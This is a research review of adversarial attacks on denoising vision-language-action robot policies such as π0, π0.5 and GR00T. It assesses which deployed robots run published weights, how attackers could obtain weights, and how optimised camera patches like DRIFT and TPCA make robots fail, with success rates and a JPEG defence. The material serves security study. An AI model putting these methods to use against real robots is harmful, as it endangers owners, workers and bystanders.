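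| Chosen bit flips | exact | a program on the same computer | nothing, unless there is a trigger |
| Chosen starting noise | none | control of the random numbers | nothing |
| Direct commands | none | control of the policy's output or the motors | nothing |

Verifying the files, encrypting the network and checking the weights in memory for changes can close several of these routes, but the camera will still capture a patch placed in front of it. An inspection of the software afterwards won't find anything altered. If someone has removed the patch by then, the failure may look like one of the policy's ordinary mistakes.

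The remaining alternative for this attacker is to put tape over the camera lens. If any stoppage will do, tape is the better choice, and Gilmer and colleagues' objection holds. Computing gradients is worthwhile when the attacker wants the failure to look accidental, wants one printed design to work on many robots, or wants the robot to take a particular wrong action. Huang and colleagues' patches often made MolmoAct carry out the attacker's task, which tape cannot do.

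## Which deployed robots run published weights

Researchers who give the attacker full access assume that many robots run published weights unchanged. Those who give the attacker a related model assume that few do. Pang and colleagues go further and argue that in real deployments the policy is proprietary and the attacker has no similar robot policy to use instead. Neither side counts the robots that run published weights. Developers' release notes and a few deployment reports don't provide a count either, but they show that each assumption is wrong for some robots.

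### What anyone can download

The best-documented public robot policies belong to two families, the π series from Physical Intelligence and GR00T from NVIDIA. The table shows their status in early December 2026.

| Policy | Weights | Licence | Developer's own fine-tuned checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | public since February 2025 | Apache 2.0, plus Google's Gemma terms | household tasks on ALOHA robots; DROID; LIBERO |
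| π0.5 | public since September 2025 | Apache 2.0, plus Google's Gemma terms | DROID; LIBERO |
| π0.6, π0.7 | not in the public repository | none | none |
| GR00T N1.7 | public since April 2026 | Apache 2.0 or NVIDIA's own open licence | one task on a Unitree G1; LIBERO; a medical version |
| GR00T 2 | promised for December 2026 | "open source" | none announced |

Physical Intelligence's *openpi*, the public repository for the π series, offers base checkpoints to adapt and fine-tuned ones meant to run directly on a particular robot. The fine-tuned checkpoints include some for ALOHA, a low-cost robot with two arms, and DROID, a standard laboratory set-up with a single Franka arm. The ALOHA checkpoints are for folding towels, unpacking a food container or uncapping a pen. The DROID recordings and the data for the pen task are public, but the company trained the towel policy on internal data.

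π0.5 is covered by two sets of licence terms. The uploader of *pi05 subtask*, a version derived from π0.5, explains that the weights inherit the permissive Apache 2.0 licence from openpi and are also subject to Google's Gemma terms because the policy descends from a Gemma model.

In April, NVIDIA (2026) released GR00T N1.7, which uses a diffusion transformer to denoise actions, and advertised it as ready for production use in factories. *GR00T N1.7 ApplePnP V1* is a task-ready version that puts an apple on a plate, trained on 402 demonstrations from a remotely controlled Unitree G1 humanoid. NVIDIA also names the dataset for *GR00T H N1.7*, the medical version.

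GR00T's licence is less clear than π0.5's. An NVIDIA developer guide lists it as Apache 2.0, but NVIDIA's model card for the LIBERO version lists the company's own Open Model License. The practical difference may be small, since a similarly named agreement that NVIDIA (2026) issued in April allows commercial use and modified versions. Earlier releases caused more doubt. In *Clarification on GR00T License for Commercial Use*, a developer asked on NVIDIA's forum whether the licence on the weights allowed fine-tuning GR00T for industrial robots.

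A model's licence determines whether a company can lawfully build a product on its weights, though it won't stop an attacker from downloading them. NVIDIA describes GR00T N1.7 as the first open, commercially usable VLA for general humanoid skills, so products built on GR00T weights have had little time to appear.

GR00T 2 predicts a video of the next few seconds and the motion that would produce it. According to Infobae's *Nvidia presentó un modelo de IA que enseña a robots* (2026), NVIDIA's head of robotics, Jim Fan, said in November that NVIDIA would release the weights in December, along with those of a smaller version that runs inside a humanoid. NVIDIA has already published about a quarter of the 402,730 hours of human video it trained the model on.

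Anyone can also download SmolVLA's base checkpoint and the older Diffusion Policy checkpoints that Chen and colleagues attacked, although the latter perform simulated tasks.

### Which leading policies stay closed

Physical Intelligence's newest general policy is no longer available for anyone to download, as it was in February 2025. The company announced π\*0.6 in November 2025 and π0.7 in April 2026, and since October 13, 2026 it has offered its latest models through an API. *pi0.5 base*, a copy of the public weights converted to another file format by its uploader, lists the π0 family and three versions of π0.5 in the company's public storage, and nothing newer.

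Other developers have never published their best policies. Understanding Robots' *Why the emergence of robotics APIs is a big deal* reports that the start-up Generalist opened a waiting list for its API on the same day, and that Google has restricted access to its best robot models for more than a year. The humanoid maker Figure has talked only about selling its software together with its hardware. Some of these policies may not use denoising, so they are evidence about robot policies in general rather than denoising policies specifically.

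Pang and colleagues are therefore right that leading policies are proprietary, but wrong to suppose that an attacker never has a related robot policy. An attacker targeting a robot that runs π0.6, for example, can download its predecessor, π0.5, though it is unclear how much the two have in common.

### Why owners fine-tune

Physical Intelligence (2025) expected most users of π0 to fine-tune it, and warned that it "may or may not work for you". The company developed the model for its own robots, which differ from those most laboratories own. But it said the base model could perform some tasks from its training data, such as taking toast out of a toaster, without further training.

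A policy learns to connect what its cameras show with how the arm should move. If the owner moves a camera, the same cup appears in a different part of the image, and a motion that once reached it may miss. The number of joints also varies between robots. SmolVLA controls a small hobby arm with six numbers per action, while a GR00T policy for a G1 humanoid with dexterous hands outputs 26. A base checkpoint must learn what each of those numbers does on the new robot.

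Even with the same joints, the numbers need the right scale. Developers usually train a policy on scaled actions, roughly between −1 and 1, and convert the output back into real movements. One common conversion is

a = q01 + (z + 1) · (q99 − q01) / 2

A policy's output for each joint is converted into a movement using the 1st and 99th percentiles of that joint's movements in the training data. If those percentiles are −10 and 10 degrees, an output of 0.5 moves the joint 5 degrees. If they are −40 and 40 degrees, the same output moves it 20 degrees. Owners store the percentiles in a small file next to the weights. An attacker who has the weights but not this file can still compute gradients, but doesn't know how large a movement an output represents and has to guess how the policy scales the joint positions it takes as input.

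Then there is the task itself. A company that packs cosmetics needs a policy that has seen its boxes.

Fine-tuning takes much less data and computing than training a policy from scratch. The next table compares the developers' figures with those from Bühler and Schutera's SmolVLA experiment and from two users who uploaded their own fine-tuned models. The users' models are *pi05-droid-franka-lora*, a π0.5 policy that puts a blue cup into a red one, and *GR00T N1.7 – Unitree G1 BrainCo Pick*, which picks up objects from a table.

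| Policy and source | Robot data | Training |
|---|---|---|
| π0, Physical Intelligence | 1 to 20 hours | length not specified |
| GR00T N1.7, NVIDIA | 400 simulated demonstrations of one task | 20,000 steps on one graphics processor |
| GR00T N1.7, *Unitree G1 BrainCo Pick* | 1,598 episodes of eight tasks | 20,000 steps on one gaming card |
| SmolVLA, Bühler and Schutera | 320 episodes, 80 minutes in all | 140,000 steps on consumer hardware |
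| π0.5, *pi05-droid-franka-lora* | 16 episodes, just under 5 minutes | 20,000 steps |
| GR00T 2, Infobae | 5 demonstrations, under 3 minutes | about 30 minutes on one gaming card |

The results behind these rows vary in quality. Bühler and Schutera's policy succeeded only about half the time. GR00T 2 averaged 95% over 50 tasks, but NVIDIA chose those tasks from ones where the model already exceeded 80% after five demonstrations.

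Memory may be a bigger obstacle than time. For the π series, Physical Intelligence recommends a graphics processor with more than 70 gigabytes of memory to retrain all the weights. Fine-tuning with LoRA needs more than 22.5 gigabytes, which a high-end gaming card has. Running the finished policy takes about 8 gigabytes.

Fine-tuning is therefore cheap enough that a company has little reason to use a badly fitting public checkpoint. This is the main argument against Kalra and colleagues' premise that owners run published policies without retraining them.

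How much this protects the owner depends partly on whether fine-tuning changes the vision encoder. NVIDIA's example retrains the encoder, the denoising network, and the layer that passes on the encoder's features, and freezes only the language model. An owner who follows it gets different image features, though nobody has measured how much the difference affects an adversarial patch.

The need for fine-tuning may also shrink. GR00T 2 completed 40 of the 50 chosen tasks at least once with no demonstrations of them, and succeeded in 40% of attempts on average. Physical Intelligence reports that *π0.7* (2026) matches fine-tuned specialists on a range of tasks and got a new robot to fold laundry without any laundry data from that robot. A factory would not accept a 40% success rate, and π0.7 is closed. But if a public model became good enough to use without fine-tuning, many robots would run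 identical weights, and the case for assuming full access would be much stronger.

### Laboratories and hobbyists

The clearest examples of robots running published weights unchanged are in laboratories. When it released π0, Physical Intelligence showed its DROID checkpoints working at the University of Montreal, the University of Washington and KAIST in South Korea, among other places, in rooms that were not in the training data. This was possible because DROID laboratories use much the same arm and cameras. An attacker targeting one of those robots at the time could have gained white-box access to its policy simply by downloading the weights.

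Standard hardware could also let people outside universities run published weights without further training. Unitree sells the G1 to anyone, and a buyer could try running NVIDIA's apple-moving policy on it. For now, few people would use that policy for more than a demonstration.

Hobbyists more often fine-tune, because cheap arms and home-made camera mounts vary so much. Bühler and Schutera's experiment used a low-cost SO-101 arm, two cameras and a workstation with a gaming graphics card, which is typical of what a hobbyist can afford. We can't tell from download counts how many such robots exist. A researcher who downloads a model to test it on LIBERO counts as much as someone who runs it every day, and a company can supply a whole fleet from a single download.

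### Pilots

*A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (Zhu, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the few documented trials on a factory floor. The robot had to place a bag of accessories in the space left inside a package. The team refined the hardware, action execution, data collection and training, then ran the system on site and analysed its failures. The work on data and training suggests that they needed a policy adapted to the packaging line, so the case fits an attacker with a related model better than one with the exact weights.

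*A Survey on Efficient Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) cites other industrial work, including tests of how well VLAs transfer to factory conditions and a humanoid that did logistics work with its policy running on board. These studies show that VLAs have been used at industrial sites, but not that companies rely on them there.

Companies named in NVIDIA's GR00T announcements may not run its published weights on their deployed robots. In January, NVIDIA (2026) said that Franka Robotics, NEURA Robotics and Humanoid were using "GR00T-enabled workflows" to simulate, train and validate new behaviours. This is development work, and the validated behaviours may not end up in a product. NVIDIA later listed a dozen companies, including 1X and Agility, that are adopting parts of the GR00T platform, and gave tools for remote control, simulation and robot software as examples. A company can use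 all of these tools and still run its own policy.

According to NVIDIA, Siemens is evaluating GR00T 2 for industrial use, Nexuni is testing it on clothes in laundries, and Foxconn is applying it to automate server manufacturing. Foxconn's use sounds closest to production. All three companies had the model before its public release, when outsiders could not download even the base model. Once NVIDIA publishes the weights, outsiders will have a model closely related to whatever these companies run, and possibly the exact policy if any of them uses it unchanged.

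### Commercial robots

Two companies, Weave Robotics and Ultra, have named the policy that their working robots use. Both run fine-tuned versions of π0.6. They are partners of Physical Intelligence and wrote their own accounts for a page it published in February (Physical Intelligence, 2026). Weave's robots fold laundry in a San Francisco laundromat. Ultra's robots pack online orders in warehouses, and the company says it has a revenue-earning fleet across the United States. One Ultra robot worked a full shift with 96.4% autonomy, and people intervened remotely for the rest.

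Neither the fine-tuned weights nor the base model is public. Physical Intelligence also added the partners' recordings to its pretraining data, so the base model now differs more from any model an outsider can download. For Weave, adding the recordings reduced missed grasps by 42% and interventions by half. An attacker targeting Weave would have to start from the previous generation of robot policy, and none of the transfer experiments described earlier covers transfer from that generation to the current one.

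Ultra reports improvements at its customers' sites as it moved from π0 to π0.5 to π0.6, so its earlier robots ran models whose base weights are now public. We don't know whether Ultra started from the same files that Physical Intelligence released. If it did, those robots were a real example of the setup Huang and colleagues assume, in which a private policy has a public base.

The policy Ultra's robots run also changes quickly. Ultra records what happens when its staff step in and trains the next version on the recordings. A stolen copy of the weights would be useful only while the fleet ran that version or one similar enough for the attack to transfer.

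Ambi Robotics runs a much larger fleet on PRIME-1, a private model outside the π family. The company says it has hundreds of parcel-handling robots in production and that it trained the model on more than 250,000 hours of operation. It doesn't describe PRIME-1 as a denoising policy, so these attacks may not apply to the fleet at all.

None of these commercial robots runs a published checkpoint unchanged, but the examples are likely to miss robots that do. Model developers publicise partners who use their newest products, while a small firm that installs a free model has no reason to announce it. Product documentation might reveal more, because the Apache licence requires anyone who passes on the weights to include a copy of the licence. A robot sold with Apache-licensed weights on board should therefore come with one.

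### How private weights get out

The simplest way for a deployed robot's weights to become public is for its owner to upload them. The page for *pi05-droid-franka-lora* offers the weights for a particular laboratory's robot and names the arm, the gripper, both camera models, the task and the public checkpoint that training started from. *pi05-base-mini-chair-openpi* includes a full set of retrained π0.5 weights, the scaling file and the name of the training dataset. People share such files for good reasons, such as letting others check their results, but anyone who can match an upload to a robot has white-box access to it if the robot still runs that version.

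An attacker needs only one copy of the weights and could also get it from an insider, since employees, contractors and suppliers may handle them during training, testing or repairs. None of the deployment reports describes such a leak from a robotics company, but a company that suffered one might not disclose it.

An attacker could also copy the weights from a robot that computes on board. On-board computing is common because a robot can't wait long for a slow network. Understanding Robots gives the example of Sunday Robotics, which moved its software from cloud servers onto its humanoid after home Wi-Fi proved less reliable than the model. NVIDIA's recommended workflow also ends with the policy running on a Jetson Thor, a computer small enough to fit inside a robot. The smaller GR00T 2 takes 124 milliseconds per prediction on that computer.

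In a tutorial for the same computer, Seeed Studio's *Fine-tune GR00T N1.7 for reBot Arm and Deploy on Jetson Thor*, the user downloads a GR00T policy into an ordinary folder. A manufacturer can encrypt its files, but the robot has to decrypt the weights to use them. Understanding Robots considers weights hard to secure even on robots that the developer builds itself, and expects that another hardware maker could easily steal them. This is a commentator's judgement and does not report an actual theft. If it is right, the most exposed product is a widely available robot with the same weights in every unit, because an attacker could use the weights copied from one robot against all the others.

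### Remote inference

A policy can instead run on a server that receives camera images and returns action chunks, which leaves no weights on the robot to copy. With its API, Physical Intelligence also fine-tunes the model on its own computers, using recordings that customers upload. Customers use the resulting model over the network and never receive the weights, so their employees can't leak them. The risk shifts to the developer, who stores many customers' policies in one place.

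Most of the applications that Physical Intelligence presented with its API ran the model remotely, at sites from Japan to Switzerland, though some had connection problems. Both Physical Intelligence and Generalist ask applicants whether they need to run the model locally, so some customers of closed models may eventually hold weights too.

The server can be in the same building as the robots. *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories* (2026) notes that π0 needs at most 100 milliseconds to compute a chunk of actions that takes the robot 500 milliseconds to execute. A processor that serves one robot is therefore idle at least four fifths of the time and could in principle serve five. This gives a factory with many robots an economic reason to keep the policy on a shared machine on site. Stealing one of those robots would not expose the weights, but an intruder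 on the factory's network might get the policy for every robot.

Remote inference makes queries easier, at least for people with an account. At 100 milliseconds each, a server could answer the 204,800 queries of the DURA patch attack in under six hours, while a single robot would need more than a day. Attacking a denoising policy would take more queries. An ordinary customer can query only their own policy, but if two customers' policies come from the same private base, one customer could use their own as a stand-in for the other's. They would get outputs from their own policy but no gradients. The API is still in a test phase with a waiting list, so few outsiders can use it yet.

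The last table lists what an outsider plausibly has for each type of deployment. An outsider here is someone who has no inside help and has not broken into a computer.

| Deployment | Documented example | Weights an outsider plausibly has | Missing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory using a published checkpoint unchanged | π0 on DROID robots | exact | how many laboratories still do this |
| Laboratory or hobbyist who uploads a fine-tuned policy | the cup-stacking Franka arm | exact, if the upload is current | whether the robot still runs that version |
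| Laboratory or hobbyist who keeps a fine-tuned policy private | none named | public base | how many exist, and how far their policies differ from the base |
| Industrial pilot with an open model | GR00T 2 at Siemens and Nexuni | public base, once NVIDIA releases it | whether the companies fine-tune it, and whether the trials lead to products |
| Commercial robot with a fine-tuned closed model | π0.6 at Weave and Ultra | an older relative, π0.5 | whether attacks transfer between generations |
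| Closed model on board a robot that anyone can buy | none confirmed on sale | none by download; exact if a buyer can extract them | how well manufacturers protect the files |
| Commercial robot with an unmodified public model | none named | exact, if the outsider can identify the model | whether such products exist |
| Commercial robot whose maker doesn't name the model | not identifiable from public sources | unknown | the model, its base and where it runs |

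## What gradients through the denoising steps add to an attack

An attacker with the weights of a denoising policy must choose what the perturbation should disturb. EDPA disturbs the image features, which requires no gradient through the denoising network. Some other attacks disturb the finished action chunk, using a gradient backpropagated through every denoising step. Others disturb the velocity that the network outputs during denoising.

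An owner can privately retrain only the part of a public policy that produces actions. How much protection this gives depends on whether an attack needs gradients through the denoising steps. If disturbing the features is enough to stop the robot, an attacker can prepare the patch on the public copy. Keeping the retrained part private helps much more if the attacker also has to know how the denoising network uses those features.

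### What a patch does at each step

In the one-number example, the only right action is 1, the starting noise is 0, and there are four denoising steps. A patch in view of the camera changes the image features, which the network uses at every step. If the changed features shift the target from 1 to 2, the velocity becomes (2 − A(τ))/(1 − τ), which stays at 2. The denoising still runs normally, but it moves the chunk through 0.5, 1 and 1.5 to the wrong action, 2.

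If the shift affected only the first step, the chunk would reach 0.5 and then move through 0.667 and 0.833 to 1, so the later steps would remove the whole error. If the shift affected only the last step, the chunk would follow its normal path to 0.75 and then jump to 2.

A learned policy need not correct itself like this, because people demonstrate the same task in different ways. As *SnapFlow* (2026) explains, many pairs of noise and action can lead to the same half-finished chunk, and the network learns the average of their velocities. For example, suppose the demonstrated actions follow a normal distribution with mean μ = 1 and standard deviation 1, the same spread as the noise. That is a wide spread, but it keeps the arithmetic simple. The average action that fits a half-finished chunk A(τ) is

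m = (1 − τc) · μ + c · A(τ), with c = τ / (τ² + (1 − τ)²)

and the velocity is (m − A(τ))/(1 − τ). The network gets μ from the image. The weight on μ is 1 at the first step, then 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. At the start the chunk is pure noise, so the image decides everything. By the last step, the half-finished chunk already shows roughly where it will end.

| Demonstrations | Steps at which the target shifts to 2 | After step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 | Result |
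|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One right action | none | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| One right action | all | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| One right action | first only | 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.833 | 1 |
| One right action | last only | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 2 |
| Varied | all | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Varied | first only | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.95 | 1.24 |
| Varied | last only | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.1 |

When the demonstrations vary, an error at the first denoising step puts the action chunk 0.25 above its normal path. The gap shrinks to 0.2 and then grows back to 0.24. The later steps don't remove it because a chunk slightly above the normal path could have come from a demonstration with a larger action. The first step therefore has more influence on the result here than the last.

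The policy takes in images once per action chunk, so a printed patch can't be in view for only one denoising step. Only an experimenter, or an intruder who can replace the features while the policy runs, can produce the single-step cases.

### DRIFT's attack on the first step

Tae and Lee designed their patch attack, DRIFT, around the first denoising step. The attacker uses the policy's exact weights to prepare one patch offline, then applies it unchanged in every task, scene and run. The patch measures 32 by 32 pixels, about 2% of the wrist camera's image, and covers part of the gripper at the bottom of the view. Tae and Lee give its physical size as 2 to 3 centimetres. The attacker succeeds if the robot fails in any way, but can't alter the training data, the instruction or the robot's joint readings.

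The attacker maximises

L = average of ‖v(w, o′) − v(w, o)‖²

where w is the starting noise, o the normal observation and o′ the same observation with the patch. At the first step the network has only noise and the observation, and the noise contains no information about the right action. A well-trained network therefore outputs the average demonstrated action for the scene, minus w. Subtracting one velocity from the other cancels w, so L measures how far the patch moves that average action. The attacker gets something close to an attack on the final action without running the rest of the chain.

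L depends only on the first step, but the patch stays in the wrist image throughout, so its effect on the features reaches all ten denoising steps and every later chunk. DRIFT corresponds to the rows in the table above where the target shifts at all steps.

Tae and Lee computed each patch from 696 wrist-camera frames of LIBERO's Spatial suite, using 500 rounds of projected gradient descent on one 24-gigabyte graphics card. They also made patches that maximised the change in velocity at a single later step. Patches aimed at any of the first six steps made π0 fail almost every task, while patches aimed at any of the last four had almost no effect. This is consistent with the example, in which the image's weight falls as denoising proceeds, but it doesn't set the first step apart from the next five. Tae and Lee chose the first step partly because attacking it takes the least computation.

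They also argue that an early error cascades through the remaining steps. They gave the network the patched image at one step and the clean image at all the others, and the change in velocity shrank at first, then grew about threefold. The error therefore has lasting effects, but this test doesn't show that it reaches the final action. A growing change in velocity could mean either that the error is growing or that the network is correcting it more strongly. In the case with one right action, for example, the velocity after a first-step error is 0.667 instead of 1, and that difference is the correction. Comparing the finished chunks would distinguish the two explanations.

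### Why aiming at more steps weakened the patch

On π0, a patch did less damage when the attacker optimised it for several steps at once than for a single step. The table shows attack success, which Tae and Lee define as the percentage of normally successful runs that the patch turns into failures.

| Denoising steps in the loss | Spatial | Goal | Object | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
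| first | 100 | 99.7 | 100 | 99.6 | 99.8 |
| first three | 73.8 | 59.4 | 90.3 | 86.5 | 77.5 |
| first five | 72.3 | 67.0 | 95.3 | 84.1 | 79.7 |

Tae and Lee attribute the drop to gradient conflict. Each denoising step has its own gradient, which shows how to change the patch to disturb the velocity at that step, and the attacker follows the sum of these gradients. The gradients for the first and last steps have a cosine similarity of about −0.35, so a change to the patch that increases the disturbance at one of these steps tends to reduce it at the other.

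Dividing the length of the summed gradient by the sum of the lengths of the individual gradients measures how much they cancel. The ratio is 1 if all the gradients point in the same direction and 0 if they cancel completely. Two gradients of equal length with a cosine of −0.35 give √1.3/2, or 0.57. For π0, the ratio was 0.94 over the first three denoising steps, 0.88 over the first five and 0.45 over all ten.

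To test whether conflicting gradients were reducing attack success, Tae and Lee used PCGrad, which removes from each gradient the part that opposes another. Attack success rose from 92% to 100% with three steps and from 77% to 100% with five, but only from 15% to 31% with all ten. Gradient conflict therefore seems to explain the reduced success with three and five steps. With all ten, either most of the reduction has some other cause or PCGrad failed to resolve the conflict.

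The explanation also has a gap. Projected gradient descent uses only the sign of each entry in the gradient, so a shorter gradient doesn't make the patch change more slowly. Cancellation can weaken the attack only where it flips a sign and moves a pixel value in the wrong direction. A ratio of 0.94 suggests that this happens at few pixels, yet average attack success in the main experiment fell by 22 points.

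The result applies to attacks that perturb the input of a fixed model. The backdoor that An and colleagues trained into π0 needs a wider window early in denoising, because the network has to learn new velocities.

### Features, final action or first step

Tae and Lee compared DRIFT with two older attacks, EDPA and UADA, giving each the same number of rounds and the same pool of images. They adapted UADA to push the final action chunk away from the clean one. The table shows average attack success in per cent over the four LIBERO suites.

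| Patch | What the gradient passes through | π0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | no gradient | 3.7 | 6.5 |
| EDPA | vision and language encoders | 25.3 | 1.5 |
| UADA | the whole policy, through all ten denoising steps | 13.2 | 30.5 |
| DRIFT | the whole policy, through the first denoising step only | 99.8 | 99.3 |

The π0.5 patches measured 64 by 64 pixels, about 8% of the wrist image. EDPA also needed that size on π0, where the other patches were 32 pixels wide.

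A longer gradient path doesn't by itself make a better attack. UADA used gradients through more of the denoising process than DRIFT did but performed far worse. Chen and colleagues had already found that a one-step loss could beat gradients through the full denoising chain in attacks on Diffusion Policy, and Kalra and colleagues also used a one-step loss against that policy.

However, UADA's results on π0.5 varied widely between patches. On the Spatial suite, the average was 34.7% with a standard deviation of 46.2 points over three random seeds, which is possible only if one patch stopped most of the runs and the other two stopped few. Attacking the final action can thus produce a very damaging patch, but it did so unreliably. An attacker with the weights and a simulator could make several patches and keep the best.

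EDPA's result on π0.5 is the clearest evidence that disturbing the features is not always enough. The attack used the victim's own encoders but did less damage than random pixels. The restriction to the wrist camera may have weakened it, since it did more damage to π0 when Xu and colleagues put a patch in each of that policy's two camera views. But the result is still plausible, because EDPA moves the features in whatever direction is easiest, and many such changes may not affect the action, whereas a gradient from the denoising network identifies the ones that do.

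The damage from DRIFT still begins before the denoising, in the vision-language part of π0, whose output the denoising network uses. In one task, Tae and Lee measured how attention from the word "bowl" in the instruction was distributed across the wrist image. The area under the patch normally received 1.7% of that attention, but it received between 28% and 33% with the patch in place. The attacker needs access to the denoising network to find the right pattern for the patch, even though the pattern works by disrupting an earlier part of the policy.

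In five runs that Tae and Lee examined closely, the robot with the patch closed its gripper within the first seven control steps, instead of at around step 46, when it normally reached the bowl. The arm then moved with its gripper shut and came no closer than 18.6 centimetres to the object on average. The actions didn't have to change much for this to happen. On a scale where 100% is the largest possible deviation, the patch changed π0's actions by 8.5% on average, compared with 3.6% for random pixels.

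The patch had to change the image by more than a certain amount to work. When Tae and Lee limited how far each pixel value could move from the starting image, the attack succeeded at most 8% of the time with a limit of 5% of the brightness range, and 97% of the time with a limit of 10%. A grey patch needed about twice as much change as a coloured one.

### A simple defence

JPEG compression discards fine detail and often removes part of an adversarial pattern. Tae and Lee compressed the camera images before passing them to the policy. At quality settings of 75 and above, the patch still worked on most suites. At around 50 and below, attack success fell to between 0% and 12% on three suites and to about 20% on Long. Without a patch, the policy's success rate stayed between 71% and 100% at every setting.

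In the next test, the attacker knew about the defence and included the compression when computing the patch. At JPEG quality 50, attack success rose from 2% to 28.7%. That is still far below the result without compression, but it may understate what an attacker could achieve, because JPEG's rounding interferes with gradients. The compression is free and worth having, but an owner shouldn't rely on it against an attacker who knows about it.

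### Aiming at the path as well as the endpoint

Pan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Flow-Matching Embodied Policies with Trajectory-Coupled Adversarial Perturbations*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion about using many steps. Their attack, TPCA, does more damage when it adds a loss on the velocities at every denoising step to the loss on the final actions.

Let d_k be the change in velocity at step k, and K the number of steps. Both runs start from the same noise, so the endpoint and path losses are, in simplified form,

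endpoint = ‖Σ d_k‖ / K and path = Σ ‖d_k‖ / K

The path loss is never smaller than the endpoint loss, because it also counts changes that later cancel out. In the one-number example with a shift at the first step only, the changes are 1, −1/3, −1/3 and −1/3, so the endpoint loss is 0 and the path loss is 0.5. On its own, the path loss could reward changes to the intermediate steps that still leave the final action correct. TPCA combines the two losses and gives the path loss more weight once the final actions have moved.

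Pan and colleagues compared TPCA with the same attack without the path loss. They attacked π0.5, running with five denoising steps, on one task from LIBERO's Spatial suite. Both versions of the attack used 40 rounds of optimisation per frame and backpropagated through all five steps. In the table, the drop is the fall in success rate on a scale from 0 to 1, and the displacement is the distance between the attacked and normal action chunks.

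| Largest change per pixel value | Drop, endpoint only | Drop, endpoint and path | Displacement, endpoint only | Displacement, endpoint and path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3/255 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.41 | 1.91 |
| 2/255 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 1.43 |
| 1/255 | 0.17 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.48 |

At 3/255, either loss made the robot fail nearly every time. The path loss made a clear difference to task success only at 1/255, where the attacker could change each pixel value by a single brightness level. Pan and colleagues suggest that the final action gives too weak a signal to follow under such a tight limit and that the intermediate velocities supply more, though they describe this as an interpretation rather than a proof.

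The advantage in displacement is well supported, since it appeared in 25 of 26 paired comparisons. The advantage in task failure is less certain, because it was measured on only eight random seeds and the results varied widely. On two other tasks, the robot hardly ever failed at 1/255, with or without the path loss. At 2/255, task success fell by 0.35 with the path loss and 0.22 without it on one task, and by 0.47 and 0.43 on the other.

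Search effort mattered more than the path loss. In earlier runs with only three rounds of optimisation, the drop was about 0.07, even with the path loss and a looser limit on pixel changes. Neither random noise within the 3/255 limit nor an older gradient-based method that penalises large perturbations caused any failures. An attacker with the weights therefore still needs an effective search method.

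TPCA and DRIFT made different comparisons, so their results don't directly contradict each other. Tae and Lee compared targeting the first denoising step with targeting groups of steps, using one fixed patch on π0. Pan and colleagues compared targeting the endpoint with targeting both the endpoint and the path, using a faint perturbation of the whole image that the attacker recomputes every time π0.5 replans. They did not test a loss on the first step alone, which might have worked as well as TPCA with a fifth of the computation.

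TPCA also assumes more access than DRIFT. A TPCA attacker needs the weights during the attack, along with the live camera frames and a way to alter those frames.

### Does denoising smooth attacks away?

Pang and colleagues suggested that repeated denoising smooths perturbations before they reach the robot's actions, which would help explain why patches made on PaliGemma hardly affected π0.5. DRIFT and TPCA test that idea more directly by attacking π0.5 itself, and both stopped it almost every time with the denoising running as usual. So any smoothing doesn't protect the policy from a perturbation computed on its own weights.

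EDPA's failure on π0.5 suggests another explanation for Pang and colleagues' result, because their main attack also pushes image features away from their clean values. If that approach barely works with π0.5's own encoders, its failure with PaliGemma's encoders is weak evidence about denoising or about how far the two models have diverged.

Denoising can smooth out much of a random change to the starting noise, as Gao and colleagues found in π0 and π0.5. But an altered image shifts the target that the policy denoises towards, and more steps don't correct that. *Test-time Adversarial Takeover* reports that going from 3 to 20 steps left a patch's effect almost unchanged on a block-pushing policy.

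A robot policy denoises the actions and leaves the image as it is, so it doesn't remove adversarial noise from the image. Some defences do use diffusion models to clean images this way, which may have encouraged the belief that a policy's denoising smooths out adversarial noise. The experiments on photographs of faces in *Diffusion models under low-noise regime* (2025) suggest that even models used to clean images may struggle to remove perturbations as small as those in typical attacks.

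The main evidence that denoising policies are robust comes from *RobustVLA* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which tested VLAs on LIBERO under 17 kinds of disturbance. Six alter the camera image, five alter the actions after the policy produces them, and the rest change the surroundings or the instruction. None is an image optimised with gradients. The table shows percentage success rates for the image disturbances and for all 17 together.

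| Disturbance | π0 | OpenVLA |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise on every pixel | 51.4 | 0.8 |
| One pixel in ten set to an extreme value | 20.8 | 21.6 |
| Blur | 93.7 | 59.3 |
| Changed colours and brightness | 61.7 | 31.0 |
| Rotated image | 73.3 | 22.3 |
| Shifted image | 74.6 | 42.9 |
| Average of all 17 | 62.6 | 34.4 |

Much of the 28-point gap is probably unrelated to robustness. π0 succeeded in 96% of undisturbed runs, while OpenVLA succeeded in 69% to 75% in the LIBERO tests described earlier. If OpenVLA did about as well here, π0 kept roughly two thirds of its normal success rate and OpenVLA kept about half. π0 still did better by this measure, but the two policies differ in much more than denoising.

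π0-FAST is a fairer comparison because it shares π0's vision-language model but outputs tokens. π0 did better by only 5.1 points, although its lead grew as the disturbances became stronger. Guo and colleagues credit π0's denoising for this. If they are right, denoising gives a modest benefit against ordinary disturbances. Smoothing can't explain that benefit in every case, since five of the 17 disturbances occur after the denoising has finished.

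Guo and colleagues also fine-tuned π0 on difficult disturbances, including small perturbations computed from gradients. Its average success rate rose from 62.6% to 76.6%, and with extreme pixels it rose from 20.8% to 93.8%. They did not test the fine-tuned model against an optimised patch. In their tests on a real arm, policies trained on 25 and on 100 demonstrations of one task both succeeded every time in normal conditions, but under disturbance their success rates were 37.5% and 65% respectively. An owner who fine-tunes on a few demonstrations may therefore get a private policy that is hard to copy but fails easily under accidental disturbances.

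Tae and Lee call the reported robustness of flow-matching policies "largely illusory". That is too strong as a verdict on Guo and colleagues, who measured resistance to ordinary disturbances and never claimed that π0 would withstand a patch computed on its own weights. It is a fair warning to anyone who reads their benchmark as a security test. DRIFT's own results show how far apart the different kinds of robustness can be:

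| Patch | Attack success on π0 (%) | Attack success on π0.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 3.7 | 6.5 |
| DRIFT, computed on the other policy | 24.7 | 8.9 |
| DRIFT, computed on the victim | 99.8 | 99.3 |

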